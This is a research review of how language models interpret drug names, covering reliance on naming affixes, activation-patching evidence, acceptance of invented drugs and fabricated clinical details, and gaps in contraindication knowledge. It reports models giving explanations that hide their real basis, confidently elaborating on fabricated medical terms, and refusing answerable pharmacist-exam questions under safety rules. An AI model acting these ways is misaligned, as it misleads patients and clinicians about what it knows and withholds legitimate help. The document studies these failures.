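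The size of the no-signal group also depends on the threshold. Because the researchers subtract the standard deviation from the average signal, a drug can have a large average signal and still land in this group. If the real name raised the probability of the right definition by 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35, the result would be 0.05, below the cut-off of 0.1, and the drug would count as having no signal. The researchers call this cut-off conservative and found that the size of the group changes quickly just below it. At 0.05 the group would be noticeably smaller, though affix and whole name would remain the two main categories among the other drugs.

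Most of the multiple-choice cases, however, do look like real ignorance. Olmo picked the right definition for only 20.6% of its no-signal drugs and Qwen for 13.2%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Meditron's 73% in the open format instead reflects its tendency to answer yes to every name, which gave the real drug and the nonsense word nearly the same probability. "No signal" there means that the model didn't distinguish between the names, though it would still have counted as correct on most of these drugs.

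### Does a high affix score mean that the model doesn't know the drug?

A model may know more about a drug than its affix even when the drug counts as affix-driven, because the multiple-choice question tests only the drug's class, which the affix reveals. A model trained on everything written about ampicillin could still give dimicillin almost the same probability, and ampicillin would then count as affix-driven. The score shows only that the affix was enough to answer this question.

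The accuracy results fit this reading. In the multiple-choice format, Olmo gave the right definition for 74.2% of its affix-driven drugs and 76.3% of those it recognised by the whole name. Qwen did slightly better on the affix-driven drugs, at 80.1% against 78.8%. Olmo's difference was larger in the open format, where it treated 58.8% of the affix-driven drugs as real and 69.8% of the others.

The open-format results are harder to interpret. When Mo and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with the NR names (such as dimicillin) in place of the real ones, all 653 fell into the no-signal group in this format, for all three models. A real affix therefore did not reliably make a made-up drug seem real across different nonsense words. This makes the 12% for Olmo's open answers less secure than the 18% for multiple choice. In multiple choice, 58–70% of the affix-driven drugs stayed affix-driven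 when nonsense replaced their stems, while 74–82% of the drugs that models recognised by the whole name lost their signal.

Better evidence that something is missing comes from how often a drug appears in training text. The researchers searched Olmo's corpus for each name, counting every occurrence of the name instead of documents that also state a fact about it. They left out the drugs without a signal and compared the counts with the scores of the rest:

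| Score | Correlation with frequency, multiple choice (269 drugs) | Correlation with frequency, open (319 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Affix | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Stem | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| Holistic | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Common drugs had somewhat higher holistic scores in both formats. Ai2 also says that rarer drugs depend more on the affix, but the data support this only in multiple choice. In the open format, the correlation between frequency and the affix score was close to zero, and the stem score fell with frequency instead. All of these relationships are weak. The significant ones remained significant when the researchers accounted for how confidently Olmo recognised each real name, so they don't simply reflect common drugs being easier to recognise.

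The way a model split a drug name into tokens had no detectable effect on the affix's influence. An affix might have more influence when it forms its own token, as "cillin" does if ampicillin is split into "ampi" and "cillin" instead of "amp" and "icillin". Mo and colleagues compared each drug's affix score with how far the actual split was from the ideal one, and with the number of tokens in the name. Neither measure was significantly related to the score in any of the three models, in either format.

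### Explanations that leave out the affix

When a model relies on a drug's name, its explanation rarely includes that fact, so the user has little reason to treat the answer as a guess. The researchers took 70 drugs classified as affix-driven and asked all three models to choose a definition for each and explain the choice. Of the 172 correct answers across the models, only seven mentioned the affix. Most of the others read like ordinary statements about a known drug.

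With invented stems, when the affix was the only real information in the name, the models picked the affix's definition 109 times, and 22 of those answers mentioned the affix. Olmo's answers mentioned it much more often than the others', in 12 of 26 cases, compared with two of 42 for Meditron.

Mo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are after-the-fact rationalizations. That is reasonable for the invented names but less certain for the real ones, because the scores don't rule out that the model also knew the drug. A pharmacist explaining what ampicillin is would probably also leave out the ending of its name.

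### Mixing up drugs with the same affix

The clearest harm comes when a model attributes one drug's properties to another. The researchers asked Olmo whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis, red and itchy eyes caused by an allergy. Olmo replied that antazoline narrows blood vessels, which may reduce redness but does not treat the underlying allergy. That description fits naphazoline. DrugBank, a reference database, lists antazoline as an antihistamine, the same type of drug that Olmo went on to recommend instead.

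The model could not have told the two drugs apart by their affix, because the WHO's *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names (INN)* (2013) defines -azoline as the ending for "antihistaminics or local vasoconstrictors" and lists both under it. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27 and its holistic score was −1.52. Made-up names ending in -azoline moved Olmo towards "yes" more than twice as far as the real name did, so whatever the model had learned about antazoline itself pushed it in the wrong direction.

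Olmo could also have confused antazoline and naphazoline for a reason unrelated to their names. *Antazoline (Ingredient)*, a page on Drugs.com, shows that they are the two ingredients of the eye drop Vasocon-A, so text about one will often mention the other.

Olmo made more errors about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug. It described seliciclib as a breast cancer treatment and credited it with results from the MONALEESA trials (misspelt "MONALISA"), which tested ribociclib. It also gave seliciclib the code name ABT-199, which belongs to venetoclax, a drug without the -ciclib ending. The shared ending explains the breast cancer and trial errors well, but not the wrong code name.

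For contrast, the researchers picked two drugs with high holistic scores, minocycline and zolpidem, and judged that Olmo described both correctly. But its answer on zolpidem called an extended-release version "Zolpimistine", which does not appear to be a real name. These four examples illustrate the problem, but they were hand-picked and so can't be used to estimate how common it is.

In a larger sample, limited to invented drugs, two annotators checked 70 answers in which a model had accepted the drug as real. They could trace at least some of the claims to a real drug in 55 answers, and all of the claims in 22. Often the model had treated the invented name as an alias or brand name of a real drug. Answers that accepted an invented drug seldom expressed doubt. Gemini 3 Flash hedged in 1.8% of the cases where it accepted an invented drug with a real affix, and Olmo in 27.1%.

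People confuse similar drug names too. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) reports that mix-ups between names that look or sound alike account for up to a quarter of medication errors. Names with a shared affix often differ by fewer than five letters, so the affix that helps a pharmacist recognise a drug's class also makes it easier to pick up the wrong box.

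### Where in the model the affix takes effect

The scores compare a model's inputs with its outputs. To see what happens in between, Mo and colleagues used activation patching, which means overwriting some of a network's internal values with values saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the case of Olmo 3 7B. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The experiment takes three runs:

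1. The model reads the question about dimicillin, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. It reads the same question about dimiglimto.
3. It reads the question about dimiglimto again, but this time the researchers replace the activations for one token at one layer with those saved from dimicillin.

If the third run makes "penicillin antibiotic" much more probable than the second did, the replaced numbers carried information from the affix. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where that information is.

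In the map for Olmo, the largest effects from about layer 2 to layer 10 came from the last token of the drug name. In later layers they came from the last token of the whole prompt, where the model produces its answer. Each token can draw only on the text up to that point, so the last token of the name is the first place where the complete ending is available. The affix seems to shape the model's representation of the drug early on, and that information then moves to the point where the model answers. Restoring a real stem in the same way had much less effect.

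Qwen's map was similar. In Meditron, which the researchers tested only on multiple choice, patching the last token of the name at layer 4 raised the probability of the right definition by 17.6 percentage points. Patching the first token never raised it by more than 0.4 points.

The researchers also patched in activations from the real drug, ampicillin in this example, and compared the effect with dimicillin's. The two effects were nearly the same for affix-driven drugs, but the real drug had a clearly larger effect for drugs that the model identified by the whole name. These results support the categories with evidence from the model's activations.

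These maps describe 168 selected sets of names covering 56 affixes. Patching requires all four versions of a name to have the same number of tokens, and the team also dropped cases in which the real name made little difference.

The team also searched each layer of Olmo for a single direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in the activations, that would switch the model between accepting and rejecting an invented drug. The search worked best at layers 7–10. At layer 8, pushing the activations one way changed Olmo's answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the names it had firmly accepted. Pushing them the other way changed its answer to the definition that matched the affix for 76% of the names it had firmly rejected. A random direction had almost no effect. Because both names in each training pair had the same affix, the direction may represent whether Olmo treats a name as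 real rather than the affix itself.

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama, which of two compounds belonged to a named class, such as drugs that narrow blood vessels. They then changed only the class name. Patching that name had an effect in the first ten layers, as in Olmo, but the strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the name rather than the last token. Both studies found that much of the interpretation of drug vocabulary happens in early layers, though only Mo and colleagues tested affixes.

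The exact layer numbers deserve less weight than the general pattern because the two drug studies measured the effect of patching differently. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that patching can give quite different results depending on how researchers alter the input and measure the effect.

Olmo's developers also released versions of the model saved during training, so Mo and colleagues could check when each kind of knowledge appeared. They followed 50 affix-driven drugs and 50 that the finished model identified by the whole name. The model learned the link between affix and class first, and individual drugs later. This order would be expected if the model can learn an affix from text about any drug in the class, but can learn about ampicillin only from text about ampicillin.

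### When relying on the affix is harmless

Ai2 points out that using the affix isn't necessarily a problem, because it often carries true information about the drug's class. The affix can also help predict side effects, since drugs that work in the same way tend to share them. In *Strengthening Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance by Using International Nonproprietary Name (INN) Stems*, Balocco, Aronson and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators monitor new medicines by comparing each one's reported side effects with those of older drugs that have the same affix, and investigating any that stand out. A model uses the affix in much the same way when it predicts that a new -pril drug will cause a cough.

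Whether a model can safely infer what a drug does from its name depends partly on the affix. Some affixes are precise, such as -ciclib, which marks drugs that block a particular family of enzymes. Others are much less informative. Serafini, Cargnin and colleagues (2021) report in *What's in a Name? Drug Nomenclature and Medicinal Chemistry Trends using INN Publications* that about 17.5% of generic names end in -ine, which means only that the substance is an alkaloid or another organic base. A few names don't follow the naming rules. Budipine ends like the blood-pressure drug amlodipine, but the WHO lists it as a treatment for depression and Parkinson's disease. In a random sample of 71 generic names, Bryan and colleagues found 43 that the WHO's handbook listed as using their affix as defined. The other 28 were missing from the handbook or listed as lacking the preferred affix, so a model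 often has no reliable affix to use.

Whether the affix is enough also depends on the question. It is a sound basis for answering questions about what a whole class has in common, but not about a dose, trial results or a danger specific to one drug. All statins can damage muscle, for example, and a model using only the ending of cerivastatin's name could correctly warn about it. But Balocco and colleagues report that cerivastatin caused 3.16 cases of fatal muscle breakdown per million prescriptions, against 0.19 for other statins, so a warning based on the class would have understated that risk about seventeenfold. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, caused liver failure that doctors did not see with the other -glitazones, so a model relying on the affix would not have warned about it.

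Larger models have probably learned about far more individual drugs than the three models that Mo and colleagues analysed, and so rely less on the affix for common drugs. But there are no such scores for larger models. In the multiple-choice test, larger models were *more* likely to apply an affix's meaning to an invented name, perhaps because they have learned the affixes better.

Reliance on the affix could also partly explain why models are less accurate on brand names. Replacing lisinopril with Zestril removes the -pril ending, which may be the only clue a model uses. The WHO's *Guidance on INN* asks companies to keep affixes out of trademarks, so most other brand names lack one too. Mo and colleagues did not include brand names in their tests. A study could test this explanation by checking whether a model loses the most accuracy after a name swap on the drugs with the highest affix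 scores.

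## What do models do with drug names that mislead or do not exist?

Language models often accept made-up medical terms and explain them as if they were real. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one fabricated detail into otherwise ordinary clinical cases, and GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs. A warning in the prompt reduced this to 7.67%. Models also reject correct information. In a test on traditional Chinese medicines, the medical model HuatuoGPT2-7B rejected 84% of the correct ingredient lists.

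### Chinese medicines with misleading names

Unlike an affix such as -cillin, which is usually a reliable clue to what a drug is, the everyday words in a Chinese medicine's name can mislead. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models know the ingredients of 220 Chinese medicines, picked at random from China's official pharmacopoeia. Three of the models were general-purpose (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-R1-7B and a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B), and five had extra training for Chinese medicine (HuatuoGPT2-7B and four versions of BianCang).

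Li and colleagues first asked each model to list a medicine's ingredients, without giving any options. Every model got most of the medicines wrong. The researchers describe the typical errors but mostly do not count them. Some models took the medicine's name literally or listed only the ingredient it mentions. A BianCang model gave saiga horn as the only ingredient of Saiga Horn Capsules, which have ten. Models also filled their lists with familiar herbs. Liquorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but the same BianCang model listed it for 153.

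Li and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on the names. But they did not compare medicines with misleading names to medicines with accurate ones, so it is unclear how many errors the names caused. Some errors seem to come from a lack of knowledge about the medicine. Xinnaojian Tablets, whose name roughly means "healthy heart and brain", consist only of tea leaves. HuatuoGPT2 listed ten other ingredients, and when the researchers asked whether the tablets were made of tea, it answered no.

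In a second test, the models were given a medicine's name and a list of ingredients and asked whether the two matched. Of the 220 lists, 110 were correct and 110 had half of their ingredients replaced. The share of false lists that each model accepted is calculated here from its other scores.

| Model | Correct lists accepted | False lists accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 69% | 55% |
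| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 42% | 0% | 71% |
| HuatuoGPT2-7B | 16% | 4% | 56% |
| BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| Other three BianCang models | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B (Chinese) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B (Chinese) with pharmacopoeia | 100% | 35% | 82% |

GPT-3.5 and HuatuoGPT2 have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-3.5 answered yes to most lists and HuatuoGPT2 answered no to nearly all of them. Subtracting the second column from the first shows how well a model told the two kinds of list apart. The difference is 42 points for DeepSeek-R1-7B, 13 for HuatuoGPT2, 10 for GPT-3.5 and zero for the models that always answered yes.

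The last row shows the remedy that Li and colleagues tried, called retrieval. For each question, a program found the ten most relevant entries in the pharmacopoeia and added them to the prompt. Llama's accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. The researchers see no obvious bias in its answers with retrieval, but all 39 remaining errors were false lists that it accepted. The correct lists came from the same pharmacopoeia, so the prompt probably contained the right ingredients in many of those cases.

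These models are all small or old. A leading model of late 2026 would probably know many more of the recipes.

### Invented drug names

*Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, preprint, January 2026) analyses whether language models can tell fabricated medications from real ones. The task is hard because the spelling of a brand name such as Xeljanz does not show that it is a medicine, so a model has to have learned that it is.

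A model may treat an unfamiliar name as another name for a familiar drug, as models often did when Mo and colleagues gave them invented names with real affixes. That assumption is right for a real brand name, such as Zestril, though the model still has to pick the right drug.

Models also make up drug names. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which tested models on China's pharmacist licensing exam, reports that several of them produced non-existent drug names, doses or side effects when a question was obscure or detailed. If a user copies a made-up name into a new conversation, the next model has to detect that the drug isn't real.

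### Misspelled and look-alike names

Some drug names that don't exist are misspellings of real ones. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* attributes these errors to names that sound alike and to typing slips, such as hitting an adjacent key. A misspelling in a hospital record can delay treatment while staff work out which drug the prescriber meant.

The danger is greater when the misspelling falls between two real drugs. Pharmacists already treat hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, as a hazardous pair. The two 11-letter names differ in only three letters. "Hydroxazine" is one letter away from hydroxyzine and two away from hydralazine. A model that corrects it without saying so will probably pick the antihistamine, and will sometimes be wrong. Refusing to answer doesn't help someone who made a typing error. The safest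 response is to name both drugs and ask which one the user means.

Researchers seem to have rarely measured how language models handle pairs of easily confused drug names. A test could misspell both names in each pair known to be hazardous and count how often a model picks the intended drug, picks the other one or asks which was meant.

### Fabricated details in clinical cases

Most of the evidence on invented terms concerns diseases, symptoms and tests. A team led by Mahmud Omar at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital and medical school group, published the main study in August 2025. For the study, physicians wrote 300 short cases, each with one fabricated detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives the examples of a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

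The six models repeated or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Medical Economics (2025) gives the highest rate as 83%. The researchers then added a one-line reminder to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that this cut the errors "nearly in half".

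Newer models were not necessarily better. In the follow-up by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5's rate without a warning was 65%, higher than GPT-4o's 53%. But the warning worked much better on GPT-5 than on the six earlier models as a group.

A one-line warning can't teach a model which lab tests exist. If GPT-5 stopped accepting most of the fabrications after such a warning, it may already have been able to spot them but not done so. This would fit with *When helpfulness backfires*, which found that models often go along with illogical requests about drugs even when they have the knowledge to see the flaw.

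The warning may instead have made GPT-5 flag every unusual term, whether real or fabricated. Every case contained a fabricated detail, so a model that did this would have done very well. Adding cases with rare but real tests and diseases would help distinguish these explanations.

The same group's next study used false claims as well as invented terms. According to ConsultantLive's *Mapping medical misinformation risks in the age of generative AI*, the researchers gave models real discharge summaries with one piece of misinformation added, health myths from social media, and short cases with misleading claims. The models accepted the false information in 31.7% of 158,000 prompts. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Klang says that models can repeat a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note as if it were standard care, and that their responses depend more on how a claim is written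 than on whether it is correct.

That rate is well below the 50–82% in the earlier study, though the models and tasks differed. One possible reason is that a false claim often contradicts something a model has learned, while an invented term like "serum neurostatin" does not.

### Bixonimania

Omar's team put their inventions directly into the prompt, but Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team put a made-up eye condition on the internet. Bixonimania supposedly comes from the blue light of screens and causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

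Anyone who read the preprints could tell they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states that it is entirely made up. Chatbots still described the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light causes it.

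Some of these answers came from questions that used the word "bixonimania", while others came from descriptions of symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots never suggested the disease first. If a user described pink eyelids, they would start with conjunctivitis and allergies, and mention bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and brought up screens and blue light.

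A chatbot could have learned about the disease in training or found it in a web search while answering. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment with training in mind, and planted the word where it would enter Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text. But she also notes that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time.

The dates suggest that Copilot, at least, had not learned about the disease in training. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates its answer to 13 April 2024, about four weeks after the first blog post and two weeks before the first preprint. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so Copilot more likely found a blog post through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It may also have found nothing, since the words quoted from its answer contain no facts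 about the disease and could apply to any unfamiliar name. Gemini's answer is more informative because it links the disease to blue light, which nobody could guess from the name alone. Unless the question mentioned blue light, Gemini must have had access to the team's text, through training or search.

Asking the same model the same question with web search switched off would show what it had learned from training. The tester would have to switch search off, because Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search.

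An error that comes from a web search can disappear as soon as the web pages change, while one the model has learned may persist until its developer retrains it. After press reports exposed the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. This would be expected if their searches were finding these reports, although their developers may also have stepped in.

Searching is not a dependable safeguard either. It helped Llama with Chinese medicines because the pharmacopoeia is a reliable source, but a search for bixonimania in 2024 would have led to the hoax. A peer-reviewed journal also published, and later retracted, a paper that cited one of the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the models more likely to treat the disease as real.

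### Why caution can replace one error with another

A model can accept a false name, for example by treating the made-up "serum neurostatin" as a real lab test. It can also make the opposite error and reject a real name, telling a patient that a medicine they take doesn't exist or denying a true fact about it, as GPT-5 did when it said that the FDA does not list Prednisone Intensol.

If a model accepts any drug name that seems familiar enough, a stricter threshold would make it reject more invented names, but also more real names that were rare in its training data. These would include many brand names, which are much rarer than generic names in web text.

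Nearly all the drug names that people type are real, so a warning that makes a model even slightly more likely to reject real names can cause more errors than it prevents. In a made-up example, 10 of 1,000 questions contain an invented drug name. Without a warning, the model accepts 6 of the 10 invented names and rejects 1% of the 990 real ones, or about 10. With a warning, it accepts only 1 invented name but rejects 5% of the real ones, or about 50. The warning prevents 5 errors and causes about 40.

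That could still be worthwhile if the 5 errors were dangerous and the 40 only meant that users had to check the spelling, but not if patients stopped taking medicines because a chatbot did not recognise them. The wrongful rejections would also mostly affect people who use new drugs, rare drugs or little-known brands.

A model can accept fewer false names and also reject fewer real ones only by getting better at telling them apart. Llama did this with the pharmacopoeia, still accepting every correct list but far fewer false ones. A stricter threshold for acceptance could not have achieved that, and it would not reliably catch bixonimania, which can seem familiar to a model that has read about it.

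Other kinds of caution can also lower a model's score. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on the 345 questions of a Japanese pharmacist exam. The overall score counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model can lose marks on questions it could have answered correctly. These refusals came from safety rules, not from doubts about whether a drug exists.

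## Which medical facts does the training text leave out?

General reference text mentions the conditions a drug treats more often than the conditions that make it dangerous. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) found that English Wikipedia mentions 20.3% of the conditions that a medical database lists as uses of a drug, but only 9.8% of those for which the database advises against it. Small language models were also worse at questions about dangers than about uses. The largest tested, with 14 billion parameters, answered half of the questions about uses correctly but only 27% of those about dangers, where guessing would score 20%. The paper attributes this to missing text, though gaps in Wikipedia explain little of the difference in its own data. Larger models from 2026 know many of the best-known dangers, but often warn about a drug when the warning doesn't apply to the patient.

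### Comparing facts about the same drug

An indication is a condition that doctors use a drug to treat, and a contraindication is a condition in which they should not give it. Type 2 diabetes is an indication for metformin. Myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, is a contraindication for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which can make the weakness worse.

Rayeed and colleagues took facts of both kinds from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases. For each of 574 drugs, they drew three indications and three contraindications at random, for a total of 1,722 facts of each kind. A program then searched the drug's Wikipedia article and up to 40 research abstracts from PubMed for the name of each disease or a synonym. A broader term, such as "liver disease" for cirrhosis, did not count.

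Famous drugs have longer articles and more research papers than obscure ones. If the indications came mostly from famous drugs and the contraindications from obscure ones, fame alone could produce a gap. The researchers therefore compared each drug's indications with its own contraindications and combined the results in a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

OR = Σ(*a* × *d* / *n*) / Σ(*b* × *c* / *n*)

For each drug, *a* is the number of indications that appear in the text and *b* the number that don't, *c* and *d* are the same counts for contraindications, and *n* is the total number of facts. The product *a* × *d* counts the pairs in which the text mentions the indication but not the contraindication, and *b* × *c* counts the reverse. Here is an invented example with four drugs:

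| Drug | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned | Pairs with only the indication mentioned | Pairs with only the contraindication mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | | | 9 | 3 |

Every drug has six facts, so the odds ratio is (9/6) / (3/6) = 3. Drug D, whose text mentions none of its facts, has no effect on the result. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the text favours neither kind of fact.

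The table below gives the real results. The last two rows cover the 472 drugs for which the researchers found an FDA label, the official prescribing document.

| Text | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA labels | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |
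| All three | 34.0% | 26.7% | 1.43 |

Wikipedia and PubMed combined mention indications 1.8 times as often as contraindications. The odds ratio is larger, at 2.19, because it compares odds rather than percentages.

The choice of abstracts does not explain the gap. Half came from a search for treatment and half from a search for harm, and an earlier search by drug name alone gave the same odds ratio of 2.77. When the researchers counted only sentences that described a use or a danger, and excluded those that merely mentioned the disease, the odds ratio was 2.70 for Wikipedia and 2.09 for PubMed.

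### Long lists and a broad definition

Part of the gap arises because PrimeKG lists 3.3 times as many contraindications as indications. An article can easily mention all three uses of a drug, but few articles would mention 40 conditions in which it is risky. Among drugs with three to five facts of a given kind, Wikipedia mentions 26.1% of the indications and 12.1% of the contraindications. Among drugs with 13 or more, it mentions 10.4% of the indications and 8.8% of the contraindications, a difference that could be due to chance. More than two-thirds of the contraindications in the sample came from drugs with 13 or more, compared with a sixth of the indications.

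Rayeed and colleagues therefore ran a regression that held the length of the list constant, and the gap that remained was much smaller. The regression results correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.5 for Wikipedia and 1.4 for Wikipedia and PubMed combined.

PrimeKG also uses "contraindication" broadly. Four people read a sample of the sentences that mention these conditions and classed only 10–11% as statements that patients with the condition must not take the drug. Another 82–83% were warnings or descriptions of a possible harm, such as the risk of a heart attack with the painkiller ketorolac.

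The finding that FDA labels have no gap depends on this broad definition. The label's "Contraindications" section mentions only 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications, because most of them appear among the warnings and side effects. If only explicit prohibitions count, whole labels contain 2.2% of the contraindications and 18.9% of the indications, an odds ratio of 10.3.

Drug labels mention 11.4% of the contraindications missing from both Wikipedia and the abstracts, but only 5.1% of the missing indications. One risk that the labels mention and the other texts omit is torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, with the antifungal drug ketoconazole.

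Even so, less than a quarter of the facts of either kind appear in the labels, partly because PrimeKG is often more specific than a label. For example, ciprofloxacin's label has a prominent warning about myasthenia gravis, but PrimeKG lists "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", so the program counted the fact as missing.

### What small models know

To find out what models had learned, the researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 600 facts of each kind and 600 off-label uses, which are conditions that doctors treat with a drug although regulators have not approved it for them. Each model was given the start of a sentence, such as "X is a drug used to treat the disease called" or "X is a drug that must not be given to patients who have". There were five possible endings, the correct disease and four others picked at random from the same kind of fact. The model's answer was the disease with the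 highest average probability per token as the next words.

| Model size | Indications | Off-label uses | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.5% | 28.5% | 22.2% |
| 1.5B | 45.7% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| 3B | 45.3% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| 7B | 50.8% | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| 14B | 49.8% | 35.8% | 27.2% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on indications and by 5.0 points on contraindications, where it stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing.

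The test's wording probably makes models look worse on contraindications than they are. Most of PrimeKG's contraindications are warnings or possible harms, but the test sentence is about patients who must not take the drug. For example, PrimeKG lists neonatal jaundice, a condition of newborn babies, as a contraindication for lisinopril. A model could have learned a drug's risks well and still assign such a sentence a low probability, a problem the indication questions don't have.

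### Harder options and the choice not to answer

In a second test, most of the wrong options were diseases closely related to the right one, and there was a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The test had 450 questions about indications and 406 about contraindications. The researchers gave it to two Qwen2.5 models, OLMo-2-7B from Ai2, and Granite-3.1-8B from IBM.

| Model | Indications: right | Contraindications: right | Contraindications: wrong | Contraindications: declined |
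|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.0% | 28.1% | 71.4% | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 25.1% | 24.1% | 50.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.0% | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

OLMo-2-7B answered the most questions about contraindications correctly, but it also gave a wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. Granite declined to answer two-thirds of the questions and was right on 39.4% of those it answered. It gave far fewer wrong answers than OLMo-2-7B, which is safer for someone deciding whether to take a medicine.

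Some of the wrong answers may not be medical mistakes. On the ciprofloxacin question, Qwen2.5-7B chose "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia" instead of "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". The label's warning covers myasthenia gravis in general, so a doctor would be cautious in both cases. With options this similar, the test partly measures whether a model can guess which subtype the database lists.

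### Giving the models a passage

If the models lack these facts, a passage that contains them should help. Rayeed and colleagues repeated the questions with up to 1,800 characters of text from the drug's Wikipedia article and PubMed abstracts. They built each passage around mentions of the right answer or its disease family, which a real search can't do because the answer isn't known in advance.

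The table gives the average change in accuracy for the three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| What the passage mentions | Indications | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| The right disease | +11.1 points | +14.2 points |
| Only a broader family of diseases | −8.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Neither | −11.3 points | −8.9 points |

When the passage contained neither, accuracy fell because the models declined to answer more often, even on questions they had previously answered correctly. Declining is reasonable if a model treats the passage as its only evidence.

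Rayeed and colleagues conclude from the first row that models use written safety facts as well as they use written benefits. With the right disease in the passage, the models' accuracy rose by similar amounts, from 76.9% to 88.0% on indication questions and from 31.3% to 45.6% on contraindication questions. But the final contraindication score was still much lower, and it had started with far more room to improve.

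The models declined to answer 41.6% of the contraindication questions even when the passage mentioned the right disease. Declining may have been reasonable, because a passage that lists a disease as a possible side effect doesn't show that patients who already have it must avoid the drug. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which rarely declines, scored 70.7% on these questions, but the researchers think it just copied the disease from the passage.

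### Sending safety questions to FDA labels

The researchers then tried a remedy they call routing, which kept the passage from Wikipedia and PubMed for questions about indications but used one from the drug's FDA label for questions about contraindications. They tested it on the 726 questions whose drug had a label, 346 of them about contraindications.

On the 135 contraindication questions where the label mentioned the right answer, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the other 211 questions, 61% of the total, it fell from 17.1% to 12.2%.

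The gain was 3.2 points over all the contraindication questions and 1.5 points over the whole test, from 42.2% to 43.8%. Both gains could be due to chance. The models scored 43.1% without any passage, so passages and routing together hardly changed the number of right answers. They did reduce wrong answers from 30.8% to 16.8%, because the models declined to answer more often.

Using label passages for every question would be worse, since they lowered accuracy on indications by 6.6 points. Rayeed and colleagues recommend checking whether the label mentions the condition before the model answers. This is easier in practice than in their test, because a patient who asks whether ciprofloxacin is safe with myasthenia gravis has already named the disease to search for.

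### Is missing text the cause?

Rayeed and colleagues write in their abstract that models fail on medication safety because text lacks safety facts, but they acknowledge when discussing limitations that they found only a correlation. They did not search the models' training text and used Wikipedia and research abstracts as stand-ins. Web text probably also includes many FDA labels, which are public. OLMo 2's training data is available, and the researchers propose a direct count.

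Some of the evidence fits their explanation. Ranking indications, off-label uses and contraindications by how often Wikipedia mentions them gives the same order as ranking them by how accurately the models answer. Within each category, the models are also more accurate on the facts that Wikipedia mentions. In Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment, removing the relevant documents from the training text lowered accuracy on trivia questions.

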